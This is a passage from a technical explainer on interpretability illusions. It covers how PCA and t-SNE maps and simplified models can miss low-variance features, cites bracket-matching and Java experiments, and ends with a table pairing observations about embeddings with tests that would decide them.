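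Changing the projection method doesn't reliably help. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but failed to show it when there were many. Sparse PCA also favours directions with high variance, so it has the same weakness as ordinary PCA.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

The components on a map amount to a simplified version of the network's calculation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested such simplifications by running them. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket should close next, using 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting.

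They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier positions the second layer draws on, by projecting them onto the leading directions found in 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar bracket structures but often differed on new ones, where the original was almost always right. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly.

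The projection seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings, so an analyst who checked the simplification only on those would not have noticed the loss.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained code-completion models on Java, then simplified their attention heads, the units that select earlier positions, one at a time. For words that had already appeared in the program, simplifying one head to 16 dimensions left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in languages the model had not seen. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so testing on new data does not always reveal a poor simplification.

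Simplifying a model can also lead people to overestimate the original. Replacing the graded attention in the bracket model with attention to a single position slightly improved its performance on deeply nested strings.

The same test works for a map of embeddings. The analyst rebuilds each embedding from the plotted components alone, passes it to the output head, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. The analyst should do this on held-out samples from the original source and on samples from a new hospital or instrument. If agreement is 98% on the first set and 80% on the second, the map omits something that matters in the new setting.

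### The case for studying representations

These results are evidence against treating variance as a measure of importance, but much of representational analysis still holds, and Lampinen and colleagues themselves argue that it remains useful. The easy features that stand out on a map do play a causal role in the network's behaviour, though the map may not give a complete account of that behaviour.

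They also point out that causal tests can miss features, because researchers usually choose what to remove with PCA, regression or clustering, and a feature that those methods miss is never tested. A strong intervention may also overwhelm other mechanisms and make one of several look like the only one. Researchers therefore need both the maps and the interventions.

*Representational geometry*, a review from neuroscience, gives a different reason to study arrangements. Many arrangements let a classifier tell two classes apart, but they differ in what later processing can compute from them. Suppose three stages of a disease form tight clusters. A flat boundary can separate the middle stage from the other two if the clusters form a triangle, but not if they lie in a row. A probe that compares only two stages at a time would succeed in both cases and miss the difference.

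In a linear network, as with the rotated embeddings earlier, the next layer's weights can compensate for a change in the hidden representation and leave the output the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that fewer representations work if the network must also tolerate small random changes to its weights, because it then needs a representation specific to the task. This gives some reason to expect arrangements that reflect the task in networks that are robust in this way, although the exact analysis covers only linear networks.

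In principle, a system can compute with information that no simple probe can read. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. Lampinen and colleagues use it as the extreme case, but note that it is too slow for many practical purposes. Similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats, and could be one reason why different networks often learn similar representations.

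### Matching each observation to a test

The table assumes that the plotted samples are held out and that the separation has passed the controls described earlier.

| Observation | Claim it supports | Rival explanation | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clusters by class | The embeddings contain class information that extends to new samples | The head relies on another direction, or the clusters reflect the hospital | Remove the component and compare the flipped predictions with those from matched random directions, separately for each hospital |
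| A gradient by age or another metadata field | A probe can read the field from this component | The field merely accompanies the disease, or the network encodes it without using it | Remove the field with mean projection or LEACE, compare with random directions, then give the field back and see whether performance recovers |
| A smooth path between two samples | Something about the inputs changes gradually in this direction | Averaging or the decoder created the smoothness, or the output does not depend on the change | Move real embeddings along the direction in small steps, within their normal range, and see whether the output changes steadily and more than along random directions |
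| No visible separation | The plotted components contain little information about the property | The network represents the property in a direction with low variance | Train a probe on the full embeddings, then check whether the head still works with the plotted components alone |
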